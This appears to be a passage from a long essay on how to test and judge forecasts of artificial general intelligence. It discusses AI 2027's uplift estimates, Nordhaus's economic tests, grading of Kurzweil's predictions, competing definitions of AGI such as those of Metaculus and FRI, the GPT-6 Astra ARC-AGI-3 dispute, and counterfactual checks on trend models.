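A forecaster needs many assumptions to get from a theory to a number, so a wrong number doesn't necessarily mean the theory is wrong. *AI 2027* did badly on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up work on software for AI. The forecasters themselves estimated that uplift at the end of 2025 was about what they had originally assumed for the start of that year, so a year of predicted progress seemed not to have happened.

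The AI Futures Project blames the starting value for the poor score. A randomised trial by METR found that open-source developers took longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, but the project points out that this result wasn't available when *AI 2027* came out. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders wrote that the poor score came mostly from correcting the starting value, and that the predicted rate of improvement was less affected.

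This is a believable excuse, because the trial was somebody else's work and would have lowered anyone's estimate. But it should also affect the forecast. In August, Lifland and colleagues dated the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. In the simplest version of their method, uplift minus 1, the extra speed that AI provides, doubles at a steady rate:

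months to wait = doubling time × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

where u is today's uplift in coding and U is the uplift at which the automated coder exists. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were 2 for u, 20 for U and five months for the doubling time. The extra speed then has to grow 19-fold, which takes 4.2 doublings or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028.

The forecast date depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a later METR study, as something like a lower bound. METR thought the study underestimated uplift because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, who may well exaggerate, reported an average of 4. If the other two numbers stay the same, the automated coder arrives in spring 2030 with an uplift of 1.04 and in autumn 2027 with an uplift of 4. A forecaster who lowers the starting value therefore has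 to accept a later date or find a reason for faster growth.

An advantage of this method is that the threshold is in the same unit as the trend, as Kasparov's rating was in the chess forecast of 1995. Researchers can also keep measuring uplift as it approaches 20. But an AI that does all of a company's programming is not an AGI, so even a successful test would leave the step from that AI to AGI untested.

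### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The economist William Nordhaus worked out what today's economic statistics should look like if a theory of runaway growth were true. In his version, businesses produce goods with labour and rapidly improving "information capital" (computers, software and the like). The long-run outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily businesses replace one input with the other when their relative costs change.

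In a simplified form, Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, calculates growth as

growth of output = α × growth of effective capital + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is the share of income that goes to capital, and effective capital is the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. If the elasticity is above 1, businesses shift towards the input that keeps getting better, and α rises towards 1. Output then consists almost entirely of what computers produce, part of it goes into making more computers, and growth accelerates without limit. If the elasticity is below 1, labour remains the bottleneck. In that case α falls towards zero, output grows no faster than the labour force, and better computers eventually stop mattering. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and computers that improve by 10% a year, growth explodes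 after about 70 years.

Nordhaus derived five signs of an approaching singularity from this theory and checked them against US data. He added a sixth test in case official statistics were missing rapid growth.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Close to 1, with too much uncertainty to say more | Ambiguous |
| Faster productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and only 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
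| A rising share of income for capital | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output slowly falling since 1960 | Negative |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, although the share of computers themselves had fallen recently | Positive |
| Unmeasured progress showing up in other industries | No broad increase in their productivity growth | Negative |

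He extended the two positive trends to estimate how far away a singularity might be. He defined the singularity as growth of more than 20% a year, which his simulation reaches when capital receives about 80% of income. At the recent rate, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and the other trend would take more than a century. He concluded that the singularity is not near.

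Unlike someone who only names a date, Nordhaus ran six tests that could each have refuted the theory. Other economists can repeat them every year to keep the "running scoreboard" he wanted. His data end around 2015, before the current generation of AI, so the published results are badly out of date.

The tests could also miss an AGI. The elasticity describes how well today's computers replace today's workers, and a machine that can do any worker's job would change it. In an example from Nordhaus, going from two pilots to one in an aeroplane doubles the output per pilot, but going from one to none makes it infinite. An economist who studied only the first change could not foresee the size of the second. Companies also need time to put a new machine to use, so the first AGI could run for some time before it affected national statistics. A negative result is therefore good evidence that no economic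 explosion has begun, but much weaker evidence about how soon someone could build an AGI.

### Looking for acceleration inside one company

Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in Nordhaus's model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Many AGI forecasters rely instead on AI speeding up AI research, an effect that Davidson modelled. If they are right, signs of this should appear inside AI companies long before they appear in the national accounts.

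According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's published safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" with two conditions. Its models' abilities must be improving, or be expected to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold.

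METR's central estimate was a doubling of the pace, but its plausible range started at 1.3 times, so the measured evidence doesn't settle even the first condition. The second condition is even harder for outsiders to check. METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from the public version had several plausible interpretations.

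The result still taught forecasters more than several years of waiting for AGI would have. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its rate without AI, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. Taken at face value, the result favours a forecaster who had given it a 20% chance over that model by at least five to one. Ten years without AGI produced a ratio of only 3.2 to 1 between forecasters A and B when each expected a constant yearly chance.

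The AI Futures team responded by moving its predicted dates earlier. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, the whole team thought one would probably arrive in 2027.

The team kept using the failed model, but only the simulated futures that matched METR's November estimate. Half of these had a superhuman AI researcher by February 2027. When the team also required an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date became later, because the acceleration then had to be growing more slowly than in most of the simulations that matched the November estimate alone. The model's forecast for November was so far off that it is reasonable to doubt its forecasts for the following year. The team looked for the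 cause of the error but found no firm answer. They also used several simple extrapolations that don't need the full model. Most gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but they extend a short, recent stretch of data.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi moved in the same direction but not as far, putting the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the date dramatically. So an intermediate result can be strong evidence against an old forecast and still leave the new date very uncertain.

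### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring is meant to get careful answers to questions that can't be scored for decades. Organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters that don't communicate with each other. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median forecast, and the organisers score the prediction as soon as that median is known. For example, if the other group's median probability of AGI by 2040 is 35%, a forecaster who predicted 33% scores better than one who predicted 60%.

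The idea is that both groups are trying to work out the truth, so a forecaster who wants to predict the other group's views should study the same evidence and reason well about it. This gives people a reason to make an effort now on a question that may not be resolved during their careers.

However, the scores measure agreement rather than accuracy. If both groups have read the same influential report and it is wrong by twenty years, everyone can still score well. The method can also penalise forecasters for using what they know. A forecaster who has a good argument for 60%, but doubts that the other group has thought of it, will score better by answering 35%. Organisers can test the method's accuracy on questions that resolve within a year or two, but the results might not carry over to AGI, because skilled forecasters may share a mistake about AGI that they don't share about next year's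 elections.

Forecasters can also be misled by agreement between their own methods. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated when the automated coder would arrive using time horizons, uplift and company revenue, and got similar dates from all three. Kokotajlo took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. But the same people had guessed the important inputs for all three methods. They had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Three months later, they had changed their minds about the pace of progress.

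### Dates that assume nobody slows down

Until August 2026, the AI Futures team had not settled whether it was forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if companies went as fast as they could. The supporting documents implied that the team's dates allowed for political and other non-technical delays, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The team then decided that all its forecasts would be conditional on progress going as fast as technically feasible.

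Under that condition, the August medians for the automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been late 2029 at the start of the year and mid-2028 in April, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Anyone testing his forecast therefore has to specify which version they mean.

A conditional forecast can be tested only if its condition holds. If a forecast assumes that AI companies won't slow down on purpose, and they do, a missed date no longer counts against the forecaster. This is already a practical problem. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August 2026, and a wider pause for its most capable models in September. Zvi reports in *AI #188* that the company also had to withdraw its planned model GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, in which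 a model doesn't behave as its developers intend.

These events don't all affect the test equally. Withdrawing a product need not delay the automated coder, which is defined by what a company would do with its own staff. A two-week pause could delay it by about two weeks, but that is small compared with Kokotajlo's 10th-to-90th percentile range of January 2027 to April 2030. A long pause at one company might not matter either if a competitor carried on and took the lead. But if several leading companies held back for months, testing the date would require guessing how fast they would otherwise have gone.

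The condition also makes the forecasts easier to confirm than to refute. If the automated coder arrives on time despite the pauses, the forecasters were right or too cautious, but if it arrives late, they can blame the pauses, and they may be right.

The November forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecasters give chances ranging from 35% to 65% that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If none has arrived by the start of 2028 and nobody has slowed down, the result will favour a doubter who gave this a 10% chance by 1.4 to 1 over the team's most cautious forecaster and by 2.6 to 1 over its boldest. If companies have slowed down, the ratio will depend on what counts as "substantial".

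Forecasters could prevent much of this trouble by stating in advance how long a pause would have to last to cancel the forecast, and by giving a second date that assumes such a pause happens. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask such conditional questions anyway, because a government needs to know how its own decisions would change the date. The AI Futures team has taken a step toward this by changing its model to estimate the effect of policies that reduce the computing power available for AI development. The team also wants an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments took that advice, the 2027 dates would never be properly tested.

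## Deciding whether a forecast has come true

When a forecast's date arrives, someone has to decide whether the event has happened. Forecasters call this decision the "resolution" of the forecast when it is made by stated criteria. The decision can be easy. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did so in 1997. His prediction that computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" by 2009 is harder to judge. People who graded his predictions for 2009, all from the same book, disagreed about how many had come true, with results ranging from 30% to 94%.

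### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

The book was *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues split the 2009 predictions into 172 statements and had nine volunteers grade them. Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and graded as many as they liked. They graded between ten and 172 statements each, making 531 assessments in total.

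| Grade | Assessments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True | 146 | 27% |
| Weakly true | 82 | 15% |
| Could not be classified | 58 | 11% |
| Weakly false | 73 | 14% |
| False | 172 | 32% |

Armstrong and colleagues count "true" and "weakly true" as correct, which gives 42%. Accepting only "true" gives 27%, and leaving out the unclassified cases gives 48%.

Kurzweil's own figures are about twice as high. In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions that looked wrong. According to the science journalist John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, in IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil replied that he had made 108 predictions, of which 89 were entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. Counting both categories as correct gives 94%. Later that year, Kurzweil's *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010) reviewed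 147 predictions one by one and rated 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct and three wrong, which gives 86% by the same method.

Kurzweil and the volunteers must have disagreed about what the predictions meant or what the world was like in 2009, because differences in how they added up the grades, divided the text and treated dates are too small to explain this gap. If every grade except a plain "false" counted as correct, the volunteers' figure would rise to 68%, which is still below the 78% that Kurzweil called entirely correct. Dividing the text more finely also makes little difference. If the 172 statements were Kurzweil's 147 predictions cut into smaller pieces, and all 25 extra pieces had failed, he would still have 127 right out of 172, or 74%. Leniency about dates adds little, because only 12 of his 147 grades depended on it and the volunteers also allowed two extra years.

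### What counts as "common"

*Assessing Kurzweil the gory details* reproduces the volunteers' instructions. They were not to mark a prediction down for being trivial or give it the benefit of the doubt. When a statement contained a word like "routinely", they had to ask what a reader in 1999 would have imagined, and whether that reader could have profited from believing the statement.

Kurzweil tended to judge his predictions by whether their wording could reasonably describe what existed in 2010. He marked the prediction about clothing and jewellery as correct, citing, among other things, music players worn on sleeves and a range of jackets with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He called this essentially correct after counting the printer on a person's desk and noting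 that one device can contain several processors.

Kurzweil also stood by his claim that three-dimensional chips were in common use, because makers of image sensors and some other components already stacked their circuits vertically. Rennie calls such chips a niche product, and Kurzweil's own review cites analysts who expected one advanced type to reach only 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015. He could defend each of these readings on its own, but they all favour him, and honest misunderstandings would sometimes have counted against him.

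People can disagree about how to judge even a numerical prediction. Kurzweil had expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010, IBM was building a machine that fast for 2012, which would make it nearly eight times as fast as the fastest machine then running. One critic called the prediction "wildly, laughably wrong", while Kurzweil considered it off by a few years. If speed doubles every year, being wrong by a factor of eight in speed is the same error as being wrong by three years.

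The volunteers may also have made mistakes in the opposite direction. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post that announced the results, pointed out that people who don't follow new technology will mark some true statements as false. Speech translation apps, for example, had reached phones only in the second half of 2009. The commenter suggested showing the volunteers Kurzweil's arguments and counting how many grades they changed, which would have helped distinguish ignorance of the technology from disagreement about what the predictions meant.

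Other judges were harsher. Volunteers on the website Youtopia graded all but one of the 172 statements, and found 30% at least weakly true and 57% at least weakly false. Armstrong and colleagues trust this result less because the volunteers could choose which statements to grade and could see one another's answers. According to The New Atlantis, Alex Knapp of Forbes also found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The lowest score comes from Luu, who found in *Futurist predictions* that 7% of the predictions in a Wikipedia list were accurate. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis had cited the same list when he repeated Kurzweil's figure of 86%.

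| Judge | What they graded | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 predictions for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 predictions for 2009 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 of the same statements | 30% |
| Luu | A Wikipedia list | 7% |

None of these percentages means much unless we know how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, so Kurzweil got half marks even though the only interesting part of the forecast was wrong. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless find 42% impressive, because many of the statements were quite specific.

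Comparing forecasters graded by the same person is more informative. Luu gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the futurist Patrick Dixon 10%, so Kurzweil's 7% was ordinary for a futurist by Luu's strict standard. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against people who had made rash ones.

### From 2019 to 2029

Twenty years after the book came out, 34 new volunteers graded 105 of its statements about 2019. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the result as 12% true, 12% weakly true, 10% undecided, 15% weakly false and 52% false. The share rated true or weakly true fell from 42% to 24%. Five statements, all about convincing virtual presence or touch, were judged false by every volunteer who graded them.

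Two other predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, arguably came true a few months later because of a pandemic, which had nothing to do with Kurzweil's reasoning. A grader who looked only at outcomes in 2020 would have wrongly counted them as evidence for his theory.

Some readers think that Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 had mostly come true by 2019. If so, he might always be ten years too early, or he might expect everything to happen twice as fast as it does. Both explanations fit the 2009 predictions, but under the first, his predictions for 2019 would come true around 2029, and under the second, around 2039. For a prediction about 2029, the dates would be 2039 and 2059. Grading the 2019 predictions again in 2029 would therefore help to show which explanation, if either, is right.

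There is also a reason to judge Kurzweil's date for AGI less harshly. Another commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology, but that his predictions about software were much more accurate. Speech recognition and machine translation had become good enough just before 2019, and few people in 1999 would have forecast that by extending trends in the methods then in use.

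Kurzweil hasn't moved this date. *2032년 이후 노화로 죽지 않는 시대 온다…AI로 수명 되돌려* (이, 2026) reports that he told a conference in April 2026 that AGI may be vaguely defined but will certainly exist by 2029 at the latest. In September, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* still gave his date as around 2029. But he has moved his date for when medicine will add a year to life expectancy every year. In 2001 he expected this within ten years, in 2016 around 2029, and in 2026 by 2032.

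Kurzweil's earlier forecast for 2029 was that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversing with both. In 2002 he bet $20,000 on this against the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, with detailed rules for the test. If a machine passed in 2033, Kapor would win the money, but Kurzweil has already said he would still consider his own vision "essentially correct", because Kapor's real position is that such a machine is centuries away, if it ever comes.

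This argument is reasonable, because a pass in 2033 would be much stronger evidence against "not for centuries" than against "2029". But the argument gives Kurzweil's forecast two resolution rules, one for the bet and a looser one for his reputation, and he has not said how late a machine could pass before the forecast failed under the looser rule too.

### Four rules for recognising AGI

An AGI forecast needs a rule of this kind more than most, because people disagree about the event itself as well as the date. Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast the same questions, tries to settle this by listing tests. For Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), one system has to do four things:

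- pass a fairly weak form of the Turing test, of the type once used for a competition called the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a set of Winograd schemas, sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play and explore all 24 rooms

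The system also has to be unified, so that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. Metaculus chose tasks that a typical college-educated person could easily complete.

Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and audio, with judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also answer expert questions across many fields, solve programming problems like those in job interviews, and assemble a complicated model car. Only some humans need to be able to do these tasks. The researcher Andy Matuschak thinks the stronger criteria describe a weak superintelligence rather than an AGI.

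*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), uses expert judgment instead of tests. It counts AGI as existing once most members of FRI's expert panel agree that it does. To meet its definition, a machine must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming that it does, the median year was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

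The 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving by 2100, so people can easily misread it. An expert who gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes by 2100, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050, so the year by which that expert thinks AGI is as likely as not must be later than 2050.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose scoring machines on ten abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, including mathematics, reading and writing, and long-term memory. Each ability is worth 10%, and a machine with 100% would match a well-educated adult. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%.

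| Rule | Who or what decides | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Four tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, first general AI | Four harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| FRI | A majority of its expert panel | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A score of 100% on ten abilities | None given |

The Metaculus dates are from late July 2026. A prediction of "AGI by 2030" could be right under one of these rules and wrong by decades under another. The gap between 2028 and 2050 may come partly from who was asked, because Metaculus and FRI survey different people. But the two Metaculus questions attract similar forecasters, and their dates are still four years apart.

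Two scores, such as those Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5, are also too few to establish a reliable trend. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4 and scored 30 percentage points higher, and at that rate a model would reach 100% in early 2029. But the last points may be the hardest to gain, since the researchers found an especially serious weakness in storing new long-term memories. Weighting the abilities equally affects how fast the score seems to rise, but not when it reaches 100%, because that requires full marks on every ability.

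### Waiting for an Atari game

In July 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI on 2 May 2027, about 22 months later. Their forecast moved to 11 April 2028 by early 2026 and to 23 August 2028 by late July 2026, when that date was 25 months away. The expected wait grew even though AI models improved greatly during that year.

Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports a claim by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, that models had met three of the four criteria by February 2026. He credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game. These results don't strictly count, since one system has to pass everything, but newer models could very likely repeat them. AI companies earn little by teaching a chatbot to play a game from the 1980s, so the question may stay open because nobody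 has tried, rather than because AI isn't intelligent enough.

Metaculus's median date for the harder question has also moved. It was April 2030 in February 2025, July 2032 in August 2025, September 2032 in March 2026 and October 2032 in July 2026. Forecast dates can differ even when the criteria are the same. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, on the betting site Manifold, uses the same criteria and has shown an expected date in 2036. That figure is an average, and a few very late dates raise an average much more than they raise Metaculus's median.

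### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 some commentators declared that AGI had arrived. OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and the ARC Prize Foundation published the model's results on ARC-AGI-3 the same day. This test consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player must discover. People can solve all of them, but the best AI model scored about 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March.

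In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% with its standard harness, the software that presents the tasks to a model and returns its moves. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Marcus disputed that it was, as the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported a few days later.

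The right score depends on the question. To compare Astra with other companies' models, a tester should give them all the same harness, and the foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure. But if the question is whether any machine can do what people do in these environments, the score from the best working setup is relevant, just as a person would be allowed to take notes. Suppose a forecaster had predicted in March that an AI would score 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year, without specifying the harness. Despite the exact score and deadline, both the forecaster and those who disagreed could now claim to be right.

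Neither score would satisfy any of the four rules above. Winning every game in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a system can assemble a model car or outperform a good lawyer, and a high score on one type of reasoning is little evidence of long-term memory. The people who declared AGI were relying on their own rule, that a machine that masters unfamiliar environments is generally intelligent. Few of them could point to a statement of that rule from before the result. In its November forecasts, the AI Futures team still expected an AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks to arrive in the future, but that is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set.

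### Do strict criteria solve the problem?

Criteria fixed in advance would have prevented most of the arguments over Kurzweil's wording. But they only work if the tests still indicate general intelligence when a machine passes them. The Winograd schemas show how a test can fail to do this. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", people know at once that "it" is the trophy. The designers wanted a test that no program could pass just by using statistics from large collections of text. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* observes that such statistics were far more successful than anticipated.

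A developer could also train a system specifically to pass the tests. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical case in which GPT-5 gets extra training on SAT questions, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. This single system could then meet Metaculus's weaker criteria and explain its answers, but it might also become worse at other tasks, which would make it less general.

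Metaculus seems to have lost confidence in those criteria as a definition of AGI. It once titled its question about weakly general AI *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A person who forecast "AGI" under the old title may therefore be right about an event that hardly anybody still calls AGI.

People who expect AGI soon see such changes as moving the goalposts. TechRadar's *Ray Kurzweil’s 1991 AI predictions feel strikingly familiar today* reports that Kurzweil was already complaining about this in 1991, saying that whenever researchers master an area of AI, "it ceases to be considered AI". He has a point, but critics sometimes change their minds because a test was worse than they had thought, as happened with the Winograd schemas. These cases are easier to tell apart if the critics have said beforehand what kind of pass would convince them.

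FRI's panel can avoid the problem of outdated tests, because its members can look at everything a machine does before they vote. But forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinions as well as the machine's abilities, and the panel could disagree for years about a system that already exists. The harder Metaculus question combines both approaches. It can resolve through a public demonstration, a credible statement from the developers, or a majority vote of the question's author and two AI experts. Accepting a developer's statement would give a company with a commercial interest in the answer a large say in it. The vote still relies on human judgement, but the three voters would have to apply a list of tasks that Metaculus had published years earlier, before anyone knew which would be easy.

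## How to judge the theory behind a forecast

Readers can examine the theory behind an AGI forecast before they can check its date. People usually ask whether such a theory is feasible, but they may mean whether AGI is possible in principle, whether anyone knows the steps that lead to it, or whether the theory gives a date.

In his 2012 essay *Creative blocks*, the physicist David Deutsch argues that the laws of physics imply that AGI is possible in principle. A universal computer with enough time and memory can simulate any physical process, and a brain is a physical system. Fisher and Severini cite opposing philosophers, such as Searle and Colin McGinn, who connect intelligence so closely with biology that no machine could have it. If that were true of what machines can do, every date forecast for AGI would be wrong. But knowing that AGI is possible in principle would not tell us when it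 will arrive.

Knowing the steps to AGI doesn't tell us when it will be built either. Armstrong and colleagues call a theory of this kind a plan, meaning a claim that if someone decides to carry out certain steps, they will succeed. A plan can be correct long before anyone funds it. Charles Babbage produced a sound design for a general-purpose mechanical computer in the 1830s, but nobody built a general-purpose computer until the 1940s.

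To get a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how long each step will take. If a plan has three steps and each takes between 5 and 20 years, the whole plan takes 15 to 60 years. If nobody knows how to do one of the steps, the estimate has no upper limit. Forecasters who extend Moore's law, by contrast, have a date for the computing power but no list of steps from there to AGI.

### Finding the claim and its assumptions

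Armstrong and colleagues recommend starting by finding a falsifiable claim, which can take careful reading. One writer, for example, predicted an AI "Omega point" in 2040, and a reader first has to work out what would count as one.

Searle's Chinese Room is a harder case, since he allowed that a computer might do everything a person does and still understand nothing. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless drew three predictions from the intuitions behind it:

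- Philosophical progress on the difference between handling symbols and understanding them will help people design better AI.
- Programs that manipulate labelled symbols, the main approach in 1980, will not succeed.
- Other things being equal, a team that builds an AI from brain-like components is more likely to succeed than one that copies only the mind's functions.

They judged the first two correct and the third too early to call. As evidence, they cited researchers' move away from symbolic programs, which supports the second prediction much better than the first. It is also unclear how to score the third today. Neural networks borrow loosely from the brain but run on ordinary chips, so either side could cite them as support.

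The next step is to find assumptions that the theory needs but its author never stated and may not have noticed. For example, Lucas's argument from Gödel sentences assumes that a real computer program behaves like an ideal formal system, which can prove everything provable and becomes useless if it contains a contradiction. People constantly contradict themselves and keep thinking, and a program might do the same. Whether real programs resemble ideal formal systems is a much narrower question than whether AI is possible, and the two sides have a better chance of settling it. Armstrong and colleagues found surprisingly little published advice on how to uncover such assumptions and consider it more an art than a science.

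If the theory comes with a numerical model, a reviewer can change the inputs and see how much the forecast changes. But this tests whether the model is robust, not whether it is accurate. For example, Cotra's dates hardly change if a reviewer keeps only her middle anchor, but all of her anchors could be wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues also warn against trusting a theory because its author is impressive in another field. They suggest imagining that the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber had written it. If that makes the theory seem much more or less believable, the reader has been judging the author.

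### Imagining a different history

Non-causal models have few stated assumptions to examine, so Armstrong and colleagues propose testing them with a counterfactual resiliency check. The examiner imagines that history had gone slightly differently and considers whether the model would still have worked. The examiner can change the trend while keeping the outcome, or the reverse. If either is easy, the trend is probably a poor guide to the outcome. Armstrong explains the method at length in *Non-causal models*, a post on LessWrong.

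His simplest example is an invented claim that the West was bound to dominate the world four centuries after Martin Luther's theses of 1517, whatever happened elsewhere. An asteroid striking the English Channel would have prevented this dominance without affecting the theses. Someone like Luther could also have appeared in 1217, been burnt and forgotten, which would move the predicted date to 1617 and leave later history much the same. A defender will reply that the claim obviously excluded asteroids, and that Luther needed printing presses and people who could read. That reply is useful because it adds conditions the original claim left out.

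Armstrong then tried the test on the economist Robin Hanson's model of growth. Hanson treats the development of human brains, hunting, farming and industry as a series of jumps in the rate of growth. From their timing he expects another jump about three centuries after the industrial revolution, with the economy then doubling every week or two. Armstrong found it easy to imagine histories with different timing. A different climate could have kept people hunting for far longer, and more species suitable for domestication could have brought farming sooner. He found it just as easy to imagine a different outcome. If humans had descended from a hibernating species, their brains might have been easier to preserve and slice, and scientists might have copied one into a computer decades ago.

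Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns fails in the same way. As Fisher and Severini describe it, the law runs from the first chemical structures after the Big Bang to the spread of intelligence through the universe, and Kurzweil calls the singularity our "destiny". But a meteor could have delayed the evolution of life by millions of years, and a second, worse Black Death could have ruined Europe before the Renaissance. Anyone who believes that a single law set the pace of all this has to reject much of what scientists and historians think about such accidents. Armstrong and colleagues looked for an evolutionary biologist or cosmologist who endorsed the law, found none, and concluded that the law is best seen as a literary device.

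The law is much more plausible when restricted to computing. Exponential growth there has continued through several changes of technology, and Armstrong and colleagues could think of few ways it might have been stopped in the past fifty years without ending technological civilisation. But the restricted law doesn't support the step from faster computers to greater intelligence, which looked like one more stage of the same process under Kurzweil's wider law.

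Moore's law passes the test too. Armstrong imagined that Intel had gone bankrupt early, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody had discovered photolithography, the technique that prints circuits on chips. None of these would clearly have broken the trend. Armstrong and colleagues add that nobody agrees on why Moore's law works, which makes it hard to imagine what would break it.

That is a worrying reason to pass a theory, because people who understand a trend less can think of fewer ways to stop it. History also gives some reason for doubt. Soviet computers fell far behind Western ones, and some people argue that they didn't follow Moore's law at all. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling the law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". It isn't hard to imagine an industry that never agreed on a shared target, although the trend had held for about thirty years before the industry's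 roadmaps of the 1990s.

The larger difficulty is that people disagree about which imagined histories are plausible. Armstrong thought the ancient Greeks, with their steam engines and mathematicians, could plausibly have started an industrial revolution. A commenter replied that steam engines and mathematicians can't have been the critical ingredients, because the Greeks had both and no industrial revolution followed. The commenter thought Britain had needed cheap coal and centuries of social change. Another commenter pointed out that people developed farming independently in at least seven places within a few thousand years, after a couple of million years of hunting. That looks less like an accident than Armstrong had assumed, and it makes Hanson's pattern somewhat more believable. Others thought the end of the last ice age was enough to explain this, which would again make the date depend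 on the climate.

Another commenter suspected that the test amounts to counting examples. Moore's law rested on about 25 doublings, Hanson's model on four jumps, and the claim about Luther on one case. The suspicion is partly right, since Armstrong did rely on Moore's law having survived many changes. But counting examples would not have shown that Hanson's forecast depends on how easily brains can be sliced.

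Armstrong called his method informal and subjective. An examiner who uses it compares a theory with their own beliefs about history, so the result should persuade only people who share those beliefs. That includes nearly everyone in the asteroid example, but far fewer people in the Greek one.

### Effort or new ideas?

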